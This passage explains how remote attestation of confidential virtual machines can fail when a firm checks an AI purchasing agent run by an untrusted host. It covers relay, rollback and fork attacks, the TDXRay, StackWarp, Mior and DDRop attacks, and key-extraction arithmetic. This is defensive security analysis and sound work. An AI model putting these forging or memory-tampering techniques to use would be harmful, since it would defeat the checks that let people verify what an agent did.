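A report from the wrong machine can be dangerous even if the design ties it perfectly to the connection. Contrast, which runs containers in confidential virtual machines, had this problem before version 1.16.0. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), it accepted any valid report with the expected firmware and measurements, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker on the network that could forge reports, or that had extracted the secrets of any one enclave machine under its physical control, could therefore impersonate a service in a guarded data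 centre.

### How vendors and the IETF responded

One remedy is to attest after the handshake. Both sides derive a value from the session's secret keys, and the enclave puts that value in its report. A relaying attacker has two sessions with different keys, so the value in the report will not match the one the client computes. However, data can flow before the client has checked the report, so the firm must not send its login until the check succeeds. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a way to attest the current connection without changing the application or its TLS library.

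Attesting after the handshake does not protect against an attacker with a stolen attestation key, who can sign any value. To guard against such an attacker, the client has to know which machines to accept. Sardar and colleagues ask how a client is supposed to learn which chip identifiers are legitimate, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. The firm then has to trust that organisation as well as the chip maker.

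Cocos AI publicly accepted the relay finding in February 2026 and planned a binding that would reach level 2. In August it disclosed two more flaws, one of which could let its AMD verifier accept a report whose message field was empty or missing. Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta as vulnerable that month. Meta issued a new version of its design paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), on 20 October, so their verdict applies to an earlier version.

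The IETF has a working group, SEAT, on combining attestation with secure connections. Sardar's group informed the IETF in January 2026, and in July one vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors. A successor draft changes the binding and adds attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that the new binding contains no shared secret, so relay remains possible, and that the added attestation makes the earlier attestation unnecessary. Sardar has a stake in this dispute because he co-authored a rival proposal, and his group's draft is a working document that the IETF has not endorsed. SC Media reported in July that SEAT was bringing formal verification into its standards work.

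### Restoring or splitting an agent's saved state

Even when the firm has a fresh report from the right enclave, the agent may be working from old data. An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so an agent that works over weeks has to save its state to disk, which might include its spending so far and its notes on unreliable suppliers. The program can encrypt the file and add an authentication code, so the host cannot read or alter it. But the host owns the disk, so it can keep every version and give the agent an old one.

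Suppose the firm adds a limit of 1,000 euros a month, and the program keeps a running total:

| Event | Total the program loads | Payment | Total it saves | Really spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Second order | 420 | 400 | 820 | 820 |
| Host restores the file from after the first order | | | | 820 |
| Third order | 420 | 300 | 720 | 1,120 |

The program should have refused the third order, but it paid because 420 plus 300 is below the limit, and its report for that order is valid. This is called a rollback. Deleting the file can have the same effect if the program assumes that a missing file means the agent is new and starts again from zero. The firm should therefore have to authorise an agent's first start.

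In a fork, the host runs several copies of the agent from the same saved file and sends each a different order. If the file records a total of s already spent and the limit is L, total spending with n copies can reach s + n(L − s). With a limit of 1,000 euros, three copies starting from 420 euros can bring total spending to 2,160 euros, while each copy records a total within the limit.

Old data can also appear in a running machine's memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a device that discards memory writes. A host can also use a restored file to rerun the agent until it picks a favoured supplier.

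If the firm is the agent's only customer, it can catch rollbacks and forks itself. Each report includes a hash of the agent's new state, the firm sends that hash with its next order, and the program continues only from the state that matches it. This stops working when several departments order separately, because the host can give each department its own copy of the agent. Each department would see an unbroken history until they compared hashes.

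### Counters and ledgers

A monotonic counter is a number that can go up but never down. Before each payment, the program does the following:

1. It raises the counter by one and checks that the new value is exactly one more than the value in its own state.
2. It saves the new total together with the new counter value.
3. It pays.

When it restarts, the program compares the saved value with the counter. After two orders the counter is at 2, so the program detects the rollback if the restored file is marked 1. If two copies both start from 1, the first raises the counter to 2. The second then gets 3 instead of the 2 it expected, so it stops before paying.

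A power cut between the first two steps leaves the same mismatch as a rollback, so someone has to decide whether the agent may resume. If the host can make that decision, it can approve its own rollback.

The firm also has to trust whoever keeps the counter. Keeping it in a security chip in the server adds the chip's maker to the trusted computing base, and the firm must know that the chip is real and not imitated by the host's software. A counter in the chip also stays behind if the virtual machine moves to another server.

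Several machines can keep the counter instead. If there are four, and each update and each reading needs answers from three, any two groups of three share at least two machines. The host then cannot hide the latest value by rolling back one machine, but it can by rolling back two. If the host runs all four, the firm gains very little.

A ledger is a record that can only grow, kept by parties independent of the host. The program saves its new state, posts the state's hash along with the previous hash, and pays only after the ledger confirms the entry. The ledger accepts only one successor to each hash, so two copies of the program cannot both continue. A power cut before the program posts the hash does no harm, because the old saved state still matches the latest entry.

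The firm now relies on the ledger's operators, or on enough of them, to keep a single history and show it to everyone. The host carries the traffic between the enclave and the ledger, so it could present an old entry as the latest. To detect this, the program has to send a nonce and check a signed answer. The host can still cut the connection, which stops the agent from paying.

The firm may have a simpler way to enforce the spending limit. If its bank refuses payments above 1,000 euros a month, the host cannot get past the limit by restoring an old file. The bank cannot protect the agent's notes on suppliers this way.

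## Software and side-channel attacks by the machine's operator

Nonces, channel bindings and counters help only while the enclave's secrets stay hidden and its program runs undisturbed. The host is well placed to interfere with both because it installs the server's firmware, controls the hypervisor, chooses which processor core the virtual machine runs on and can pause it at any moment. Intel and AMD designed their enclaves to withstand such a host, but researchers keep finding gaps.

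Some attacks break confidentiality, letting the host read what is inside the enclave. Others break integrity, letting the host change the enclave's data or make its program do something else. Both kinds matter to the firm, which wants to know what its agent did. A host that merely watches the agent pay 420 euros has not altered the record, but one that reads the right secret can use it to write false records.

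### How reading turns into forging

The purchasing agent's memory contains the firm's rules, including the 500-euro limit. If the host reads these rules, the host can tell its favoured supplier to ask for 495 euros. The firm may then overpay even though the trace is accurate.

The memory also contains the keys for the agent's encrypted connections. The host can use the keys for the connection to the price-search service to decrypt the offers, change a price from 350 euros to 465 and encrypt them again. The approved program then runs exactly as written but records the false price.

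The attestation key sits outside the agent's memory, and losing it is worse than losing any other key because its holder can forge reports. Once someone has copied it, every later report signed with it is in doubt. Reports contain no trustworthy date, so the firm cannot separate the genuine ones from the forged ones. It can still rely on reports it received before the theft if it knows when the theft happened, but a host that took the key from its own server is unlikely to disclose that.

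Researchers have extracted attestation keys from SGX more than once. In 2018, Foreshadow used a transient-execution attack on Intel's quoting enclave to extract keys that could sign reports a verifier would accept. Intel changed its microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor, and renewed the keys. In 2020, SGAxe extracted attestation keys again, from machines with the fixes for earlier attacks installed. *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 study of how products built on SGX handled such flaws, found some still running on vulnerable machines. The study also obtained the master key that protected private transactions on Secret Network, which used SGX at the time. That key could decrypt old transactions as well as new ones.

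### Reading: TDXRay and Skyfall

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from effects such as timing, cache use or memory traffic. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates several against Intel TDX. The host cannot read a TDX virtual machine's encrypted memory, but the two share the processor's cache, which stores recently used data for fast access. The host can therefore work out which pages of memory the virtual machine has just used, and which small blocks within them. This reveals a secret whenever the secret determines which memory the program accesses.

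The researchers tried four such techniques on a standard benchmark, a version of the AES cipher that uses lookup tables, and recovered the key with each. They also used the method to reconstruct prompts sent to language models. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser converts each word or word fragment into a number by looking it up in a table, so the sequence of lookups depends on the text. The host needs only control of the hypervisor.

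In *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement, Intel replies that software inside the enclave can prevent the leak by following its guidance on side channels, which in practice means writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Cryptographers have done this for years, but it is harder for a tokeniser, whose job is to look up the user's words. Hornetz and colleagues say that application developers lack practical tools even to assess such leaks. AMD's *TDXRay* describes the techniques as known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP promises to prevent. Since neither company treats the leak as a hardware fault, the firm has no new firmware version to insist on and has to look for the protection in the agent's source code.

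Side channels can also expose signing keys. In single-stepping, the host stops the virtual machine after every instruction to observe it. *TDXploit*, a 2025 attack on TDX, bypassed Intel's defence against this. It took one step every 3.7 milliseconds and was tested against the ECDSA signature scheme in the widely used OpenSSL library. A related technique recovered an AES key from 8,986 encryptions. A key taken this way belongs to the program in the virtual machine, not to Intel, so the host could use it to impersonate the agent on a connection but not to sign attestation reports.

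Skyfall, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, reads data from AMD SEV-SNP machines. *SKYFALL* traces the flaw to a shortcut in the cache. To save time, the processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache the data is, and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so before the check the processor may work with data that the requester has no right to see, and the time its instructions take reveals something about that data. Earlier attacks exploited this for the addresses that ordinary programs use. The Skyfall team found that AMD's processors also hash physical and internal addresses, so a host can choose an address that has the same hash as a protected one.

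The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the team applied this to a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor deliberately makes the machine fail to start, but by then the processor has put part of the machine's saved state in the cache, and it does not clear that data afterward. The team recovered register values (the data the processor is working on) and a disk-encryption key. The key recovery is weaker evidence, because the team changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real host could not make that change to a properly measured machine without altering its measurement. The researchers argue that a host could instead use SEV-Step, an existing single-stepping technique.

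If that works, a host with a disk key could do more than roll back the agent's saved file. It could write any spending total into the file, provided the same key protects it against changes. AMD assigned Skyfall CVE-2026-40671 and issued new microcode.

PowerHooK, another attack that reads data, infers secrets such as parts of AES keys from the processor's power consumption, which software can measure. AMD responded that the attack exploits known weaknesses in a different way and depends on a power-measurement interface, which SEV-SNP can be configured to restrict.

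Neither TDXRay nor Skyfall reports obtaining an attestation key. TEE.fail obtained such keys from current Intel and AMD machines, but it used a device attached to the server's memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

### Changing the program from the next thread

StackWarp breaks integrity on SEV-SNP without reading any memory. A program keeps its local data and the address to return to after each function in an area of memory called the stack, and the stack pointer marks the current position there. AMD's processors have a component that speeds up changes to this pointer. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) reports an undocumented control bit that switches the component on and off.

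The bit affects a whole processor core. With hyperthreading, a core runs two threads at once, so the host can run its own code on one thread and the virtual machine on the other. By changing the bit at the right moment, the host moves the virtual machine's stack pointer by up to 640 bytes. The program then returns to the wrong place or uses the wrong value. The researchers confirmed the fault on all eight processors they tested, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5. They describe the shift as deterministic, so the host can choose its size.

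They turned the shift into four attacks. They logged in to a virtual machine over the network without the password, gained administrator rights in two different ways, and recovered a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. The last attack shows how a loss of integrity can cost the enclave its secrets. An RSA key depends on two large primes, p and q, and the public key contains their product N. To save time, many programs calculate a signature once modulo p and once modulo q, then combine the results. The researchers made one of the two calculations go wrong. If m is the message as encoded for signing, s the faulty signature and e the public exponent, then

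gcd(sᵉ − m, N)

is one of the two primes, because sᵉ − m is divisible by the prime whose calculation was correct and not by the other. Dividing N by that prime gives the second one, and with both anyone can compute the private key.

With administrator rights, the host could replace the purchasing agent after launch with a program that pays 700 euros and records 420. The launch measurement would still match the approved agent.

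AMD rated the StackWarp flaw 4.6 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Such scores are lower when an attack requires administrator rights on the host, so they are a poor guide to a technology meant to keep the host's administrator out. AMD issued microcode updates, and the researchers advise turning off hyperthreading on machines that cannot yet be patched. The same laboratory had earlier found CacheWarp, a flaw that let a host undo some of a virtual machine's recent memory writes, which AMD also fixed.

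### Corrupting the table that protects memory

SEV-SNP keeps a Reverse Map Table in main memory that records each page's owner and access permissions. The Secure Processor fills in the table when the host enables SEV-SNP, and a host that corrupts the table during this step can bypass the protections that rely on it. *RMPocalypse*, a 2025 attack, showed that overwriting 8 bytes was enough to compromise the whole table.

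The Fabricked attack diverted the Secure Processor's writes on their way to memory. The parts of an AMD processor communicate over an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. Some of its routing rules are set by the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and the host controls the BIOS. The Secure Processor locks the rules for main memory so that the host cannot change them. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that the BIOS could still change the rules for devices, which the network applied first, even to traffic meant for main memory. Their modified BIOS used this to divert the Secure Processor's writes, so parts of the table stayed empty while SEV-SNP started up as usual.

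The Fabricked attack needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, but no physical access. It gave the researchers read and write access to the virtual machine's memory and let them forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100 per cent success rate and says the host could switch on debugging after attestation without the virtual machine detecting it. In debugging mode, the host can have the Secure Processor decrypt the machine's memory. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD released fixes that November and December.

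Mior, an attack by an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers, corrupts the same table through a separate flaw that the fix for Fabricked doesn't close. The team's summary, XCA's *Mior* (2026), describes the attack as software-only, although the host also needs a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The team diverted the Secure Processor's writes into a graphics card's memory. The team believes that the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them, so it chose a card because the card could return what it had received. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, remained unset.

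The team then ran two tests, which The Hacker News describes. In the first, the team enabled debugging on a virtual machine where it had been disabled, and used AMD's own debug commands to read and write the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, the team copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious machine. AMD's genuine hardware then signed attestation reports for the malicious machine that carried the harmless machine's measurement. If the service company did this, it could run the program that pays 700 euros and show the firm a report that names the approved agent.

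Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding switched on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form. The team ran Mior on one model, an EPYC 9135 with Zen 5 cores. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be affected, but couldn't test them because it had no such machine whose BIOS it could change.

XCA blames a conflict in AMD's design, which treats the BIOS and hypervisor as untrusted yet lets them configure the network on which the Secure Processor depends. XCA also argues that nobody can exhaustively test or formally verify so many interdependent settings. If this is right, fixing flaws one at a time will probably leave others.

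Intel's record against these attacks looks better than AMD's, but that may be partly because its design is harder to study. Schlüter and colleagues gave up on examining Intel's checks on its internal network because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD publishes documentation and reference code. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged Intel TDX reports in 2026, but they used a physical device in the memory slot.

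### What a careful verifier would have seen

| Attack | Enclave | What the host must control | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Hypervisor | 3, isolation (reading) |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | 3, isolation (reading) |
| StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | 3, isolation (changing) |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and BIOS | 2, measurement, and 3, isolation |
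| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | 2, measurement, and 3, isolation |

Before the vendors issued fixes, a firm that did every check correctly could have accepted reports from a machine under any of these attacks. The signature would be genuine, the certificates would lead to the vendor's root, the firmware would be the newest available, and the report would contain the firm's nonce. After a StackWarp attack, the measurement would correctly describe the software loaded at launch, but the firm could not infer from it what ran later. In Mior's second test, the measurement itself was false.

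An SEV-SNP report shows whether the virtual machine permits debugging, and a careful verifier refuses machines that do. This doesn't protect the firm if the host switches debugging on after the firm has checked the report. The purchasing agent asks for its report at the end of a run, which is better, but a host that can rewrite the machine's protected settings could presumably restore the old value before the report is made.

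If an attestation key leaks, as in the Foreshadow and SGAxe attacks, premise 1 is false, but the firm's checks would still succeed until the vendor revoked the certificate.

### Recovering after a break

A fix has to exist and reach the server, and then the firm has to raise the minimum version it accepts. Ordinary security updates rely on an operator who wants to be safe, but here the operator may be cheating and have reason to leave an old flaw in place. The firm's minimum version forces the operator to update.

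AMD's design supports this well, because the attestation key depends on the firmware level. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the firmware versions that an attestation report must show, for example 0x1C or higher on EPYC 9004 processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the required microcode versions for StackWarp. A firm that hasn't raised its minimum versions will keep accepting unpatched machines even after AMD releases fixes.

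The dates show how long this can take:

| Attack | First fixes from AMD | Later fixes | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Platform firmware, 30 June 2025; separate microcode, 14 July 2025 | Microcode, October 2025; some embedded processors' firmware, 2026 | 15 January 2026 |
| Fabricked | Platform firmware, 26 November 2025 | Other server processors by 15 December 2025; embedded ones from January 2026 | April 2026 |
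| Skyfall | Microcode, 12 August 2026 | Platform firmware, planned for November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Mior | Secure Processor firmware, 12 August 2026 | Platform firmware, planned for December 2026 | November 2026 |

AMD supplies platform firmware to server makers, who build it into a BIOS update for each model. Operators must then install the update, which usually requires a restart. StackWarp and Fabricked became public months after most server fixes were available. Skyfall and Mior became public while AMD was still preparing platform firmware, and both teams have published their code. The Hacker News reported on 13 November that AMD was telling customers to get the BIOS update from their server maker, but server makers would not receive AMD's package for Mior until December.

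If the firm raises its minimum during such a gap, it may reject honest hosts whose server makers have not delivered the update. If it waits, it accepts machines that anyone with the published code and control of the host can attack. For StackWarp, the firm could instead forbid hyperthreading, because SEV-SNP lets a customer do so in the virtual machine's launch settings, which appear in the attestation report.

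An update does not restore trust in reports made before it. If the firm kept reports from the spring of 2026 for its accountants, it can tell from the version numbers which came from machines vulnerable to Mior, but not whether anyone attacked those machines.

If someone steals a chip's key, the vendor also has to revoke the key's certificate, which it can do only if somebody finds out which chip the key came from. On AMD chips, a firmware update produces a new key, which helps unless the thief has the chip's fused secret.

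### Are these only laboratory results?

SecurityWeek, reporting on StackWarp, says such attacks typically require privileged control of the host server and are unlikely to be seen in the wild. It suggests that the likely attacker is a rogue employee of a cloud provider or an intruder with access to the provider's systems. The Mior team acknowledges that its attack gives the host no new power over ordinary virtual machines, whose users already trust the host and its firmware.

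This answer is reasonable for someone worried about outside hackers but poor for the firm, which asked for an attestation report because it did not want to trust the host. A service company that owns its servers controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, can change the hyperthreading setting and can install a graphics card, so its normal work already gives it the access the attack requires. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP includes such a host.

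The objection is stronger if the service company rents its virtual machines from a large cloud provider. The provider controls the hypervisor and has little reason to help the service company earn a commission on toner, so the service company would have to persuade the provider or break into its systems. But a valid report doesn't by itself show that the machine is in the provider's data centre. The service company could buy a server, break its protections and run the agent there, unless the firm accepts only machines that it knows belong to the provider.

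A host would be unlikely to modify a server's BIOS to gain 45 euros on one order. It might do so if the same server handled thousands of orders, because it would have to modify the BIOS only once, and Mior's published code reduces the work. The firm's risk therefore depends on the total amount of money that passes through the machine, which the firm may not know.

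## Attacks with physical access to the server

The attacks in the last section used software and settings, and vendors could address them with new firmware. A host that owns its server can also open the case. Memory modules sit outside the processor, so data an enclave stores there travels over wires the host can reach. The host can fit an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module that can watch or alter the traffic.

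Enclaves encrypt that traffic, but Intel's and AMD's server enclaves lack two protections that Intel's earlier enclaves had, and no firmware update can add them.

### How memory encryption lost two protections

Intel's early SGX was for desktop and laptop computers. *TEE Anchor* notes that it varied the encryption at every write, so writing the same value twice to the same address gave two different ciphertexts. It also protected against replays, in which an attacker replaces a block of encrypted memory with an older copy.

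One way to get both protections is to keep a counter for each block of memory and increment it at every write. The counter is an input to the encryption, so the ciphertext changes, and to an authentication code, so an old block fails the check. Since the host could put back an old counter along with the old block, the processor has to protect the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top stays inside the chip. If each 64-byte block has an 8-byte counter and each level of the tree covers eight entries of the level below, the tree needs 8 levels for 512 megabytes of memory and 12 for a terabyte, and the lowest level alone takes up an eighth as much space as the data. The processor may have to read and check a whole branch of the tree to read one value.

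Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel changed its encryption to raise the memory it could cover from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Server enclaves from Intel and AMD now encrypt each 16-byte piece of memory roughly like this:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The processor computes T from the physical address. No input changes with every write, so the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. For the same reason, an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check that memory holds the latest value. This missing guarantee is called freshness.

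### What repeated ciphertexts reveal

Suppose the purchasing agent's program stores the number of the chosen supplier in the same 16-byte block for every order, with nothing else in the block. An observer with an interposer records the ciphertext each time:

| Order | Ciphertext at that address |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7f3a… |
| 2 | 7f3a… |
| 3 | c210… |
| 4 | 7f3a… |

The observer has no key, but can see that orders 1, 2 and 4 went to one supplier and order 3 to another. If a delivery note shows who supplied order 1, the observer also knows who supplied 2 and 4. The same method works for any secret that can take only a few values, but a list of ciphertexts applies to only one address.

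A signing key has far too many possible values to list, but a program that signs handles its secrets in small pieces. In the common signature scheme ECDSA, the signer picks a secret random number k for each signature. The program cuts k into short digits and uses each digit to choose an entry from a table of values that it computed beforehand. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries and matched the chosen ones against them, which gave them k digit by digit. If h is the hash of the signed message, r and s are the two halves of the signature and n is a public constant, the secret key d follows from one line of algebra:

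d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

Everything on the right except k is public or easy to compute from what the program signed. The researchers needed only one signature to obtain an Intel key.

Intel's remedy for TDXRay, code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, does not stop this attack. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL code that follows such rules, running in an AMD confidential virtual machine. The addresses the code uses reveal nothing, but the encrypted values it stores there do. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent the attack because it hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, not from someone who has tapped the wires.

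### What a stale value does to a spending total

The missing freshness check lets a host change what the program believes. Suppose one order covers three items at 200 euros each, and the limit per order is still 500 euros. The program keeps a running total in memory and refuses any payment that would take the total above the limit. The host's interposer discards one write:

| Payment | Total the program reads | Total it writes | Total left in memory | Really paid |
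|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 200 euros | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Second, 200 euros | 200 | 400 | 200 (write discarded) | 400 |
| Third, 200 euros | 200 | 400 | 400 | 600 |

The program should have read a total of 400 before the third payment and refused it. It read 200 instead and paid, even though the check in its source code worked as the firm expected. The example assumes that the total leaves the processor's cache between payments, which a host can force by flushing the cache.

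Counters and ledgers don't prevent this, because they protect the file the agent saves to disk, not its memory during a run. The firm might still notice three payments of 200 euros in the trace, unless the host also manages to discard the write that recorded one of them.

### Reading memory: WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers published four interposer attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the previous one.

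| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Effect on memory traffic | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext | SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | Discards writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

The WireTap team extracted a signing key from an SGX machine in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves. Intel's own quote-checking software accepted forged quotes signed with this key. The team tried the forgeries on four blockchain projects and joined the test network of Secret Network, where they obtained the secret seed that its members share. The attack reads memory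 but does not change it. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap works only on one generation of Intel server processors with DDR4 memory.

TEE.fail removed that limit in October 2025 by carrying out the same kind of attack on DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the set-up at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand laboratory equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. They needed control of the server's operating system as well as physical access, to steer the data they wanted onto the one memory channel they could watch.

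The researchers took the provisioning certification key, the key behind every SGX and TDX quote from a machine, from a server that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the best status available. They used it to certify attestation keys they had made themselves, which had never been inside an Intel enclave, and could then sign any report they liked. According to the Ritual employee's essay, one of the forged TDX quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still passed as "UpToDate". On AMD machines, the researchers took keys that belonged to programs inside the virtual machine, not AMD's attestation key. One reason for the difference, according to *TEE Anchor*, is that SGX and TDX keep the attestation key in main memory.

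The forged TDX reports also let Chuang and colleagues pass Nvidia's GPU attestation without attacking a GPU. They forged the report of the virtual machine that verifies the GPU and attached a genuine GPU report from a different computer. The language-model service they were running used no enclave. The service company could do the same to run the cheaper model while giving the firm false evidence that the expensive one had run on a protected GPU.

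The researchers also targeted BuilderNet, where the operator has money to gain, as in the case of the purchasing agent. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX to prevent the operators who assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions from exploiting what they see. In a test on an instance that was not in production, the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could read its secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.

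### Changing memory: Battering RAM and DDRop

Battering RAM, published in autumn 2025, makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. A host can then copy the ciphertext at a protected address and restore it later. All SGX enclaves on a server share one encryption key, so the host can copy a victim's ciphertext, assign the address to its own enclave, restore the ciphertext there and read the decrypted data. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that they could read and write SGX memory at will and extract the provisioning key. On fully updated AMD machines, they forged attestation reports and installed lasting backdoors in virtual machines.

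Servers check for such double addresses when they start. The interposer behaves normally during that check, and the attacker switches it over afterwards (Keysight, 2025). Battering RAM works only with DDR4, because DDR5 sends its commands in a different format.

DDRop, published in September 2026, works on DDR5. Its interposer makes a memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it, as happened to the spending total above. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that installing the interposer takes only one short visit and that the rest of the attack is done in software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, which the host already controls.

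On Intel TDX, DDRop targets page tables, which the processor uses to find each virtual machine's data in memory. When the TDX module creates a new page table, it fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps whatever the attacker left there beforehand. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server, and this step worked every time.

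What the attacker can do next depends on how the server protects memory. TDX has a default mode, logical integrity, and an optional one, cryptographic integrity, which adds an authentication code to each block of memory. The team showed three results:

- In the default mode only, the attacker's machine read the private memory of another virtual machine.
- In the default mode only, the attacker switched another virtual machine into debugging mode. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. The attacker then copied the machine's memory unencrypted and restored the original settings, so later reports showed nothing unusual.
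- In both modes, the attacker overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine of its own, and Intel's hardware signed a valid report with the false value.

The last result matters most to the firm because it lets the service company pass off another program as the approved agent. Mior did the same on AMD, but here the vendor has no patch. The authentication codes don't prevent the attack because the attacker is altering its own machine, and the processor encrypts and authenticates the data with that machine's key.

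The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the team's claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system rather than only read from it. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect on SEV-SNP more limited.

### What the vendors exclude

In its brief response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD accepts that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data. The company states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation.

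Intel also treats interposers as out of scope, according to the Ritual employee's essay, and issued no CVE number for TEE.fail. Its announcement lists the DDR5 processors that the method covers, which are the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with microcode. Both companies said in September that DDRop, another attack needing physical access, also lies outside their threat models.

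Nvidia's case is different because TEE.fail did not attack its hardware. But whatever Nvidia promises about the GPU, the customer still has no guarantee against attacks excluded by the maker of the processor beside it.

These exclusions would be less troublesome if buyers knew about them. According to an Ars Technica article reproduced by wombatech (2025), all three chip makers promote enclaves for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, complains in the article that customers can hardly know what they are getting. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the forum of Flashbots, the company associated with BuilderNet, replies that these products never included physical access in their security models. That is true of the technical documents, but it leaves the firm with a strange guarantee, which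 treats the service company as an attacker when it uses software and not when it tampers with the hardware.

### Does a guarded data centre help?

The vendors assume that somebody else keeps attackers away from the hardware, which is realistic at the large cloud companies. The Ritual employee's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would require several people knowingly cooperating.

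If the service company rents its virtual machines from such a provider, the defence holds reasonably well for the firm, as it did against software attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the remaining ways in as rogue technicians, memory modules tampered with in transit, and government-compelled access. The essay's author worries most about governments, since a cloud company that receives a US national security letter may not tell its customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. A stationery buyer can probably accept that risk, but a newspaper protecting its sources might not.

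The defence fails if the service company owns the server, because its staff hold the keys to the room and can easily find the 15 minutes that TEE.fail takes. Keeping the server in rented space in a guarded building doesn't help much if the company may open its own equipment. Chuang and colleagues note that the makers designed server enclaves for data centres whose operator the user trusts, while many products use them to avoid trusting an operator.

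An attestation report does not show which of these situations the firm is in. Someone could run the firmware that Google publishes on a server at home and get a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google. Reports signed with a key extracted from one second-hand server will also satisfy a verifier that accepts any genuine Intel chip. Guarding one site therefore doesn't protect a firm that accepts reports from anywhere.

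### Proving who keeps the machine

Several proposals address this by having an organisation vouch for particular machines. The evidence already includes each processor's unique identifier, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggested using it as a possible solution. In the simplest schemes, the organisation signs a certificate containing the identifier, and the verifier checks that the attestation evidence contains the same identifier.

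Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work this way but cover only SGX and TDX. *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel now ships them with its attestation software. *TEE Anchor* also extends the idea to AMD's and Arm's processors. Its method adds about 5 milliseconds to a check and lets the organisation withdraw a machine immediately, without waiting for the chip maker. AMD's loaded keys also tie a report to a cloud company, but other organisations can't readily use them.

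*Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a separate security chip to the server, or a software version of one. *Mind the Gap* explains that the evidence then has two independent sources, because the chip maker vouches for the enclave and the data centre's operator vouches for the security chip. *TEE Anchor* objects that this introduces the security chip's own flaws, and that each query to it takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

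A stolen key alone doesn't defeat the simple schemes, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. A key from an attacker's own server leads back to a chip that no trusted organisation has listed. DDRop's forged measurement fails for the same reason if the attacker used their own machine. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the verifier accepts only individual processors known to be in safe places, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks.

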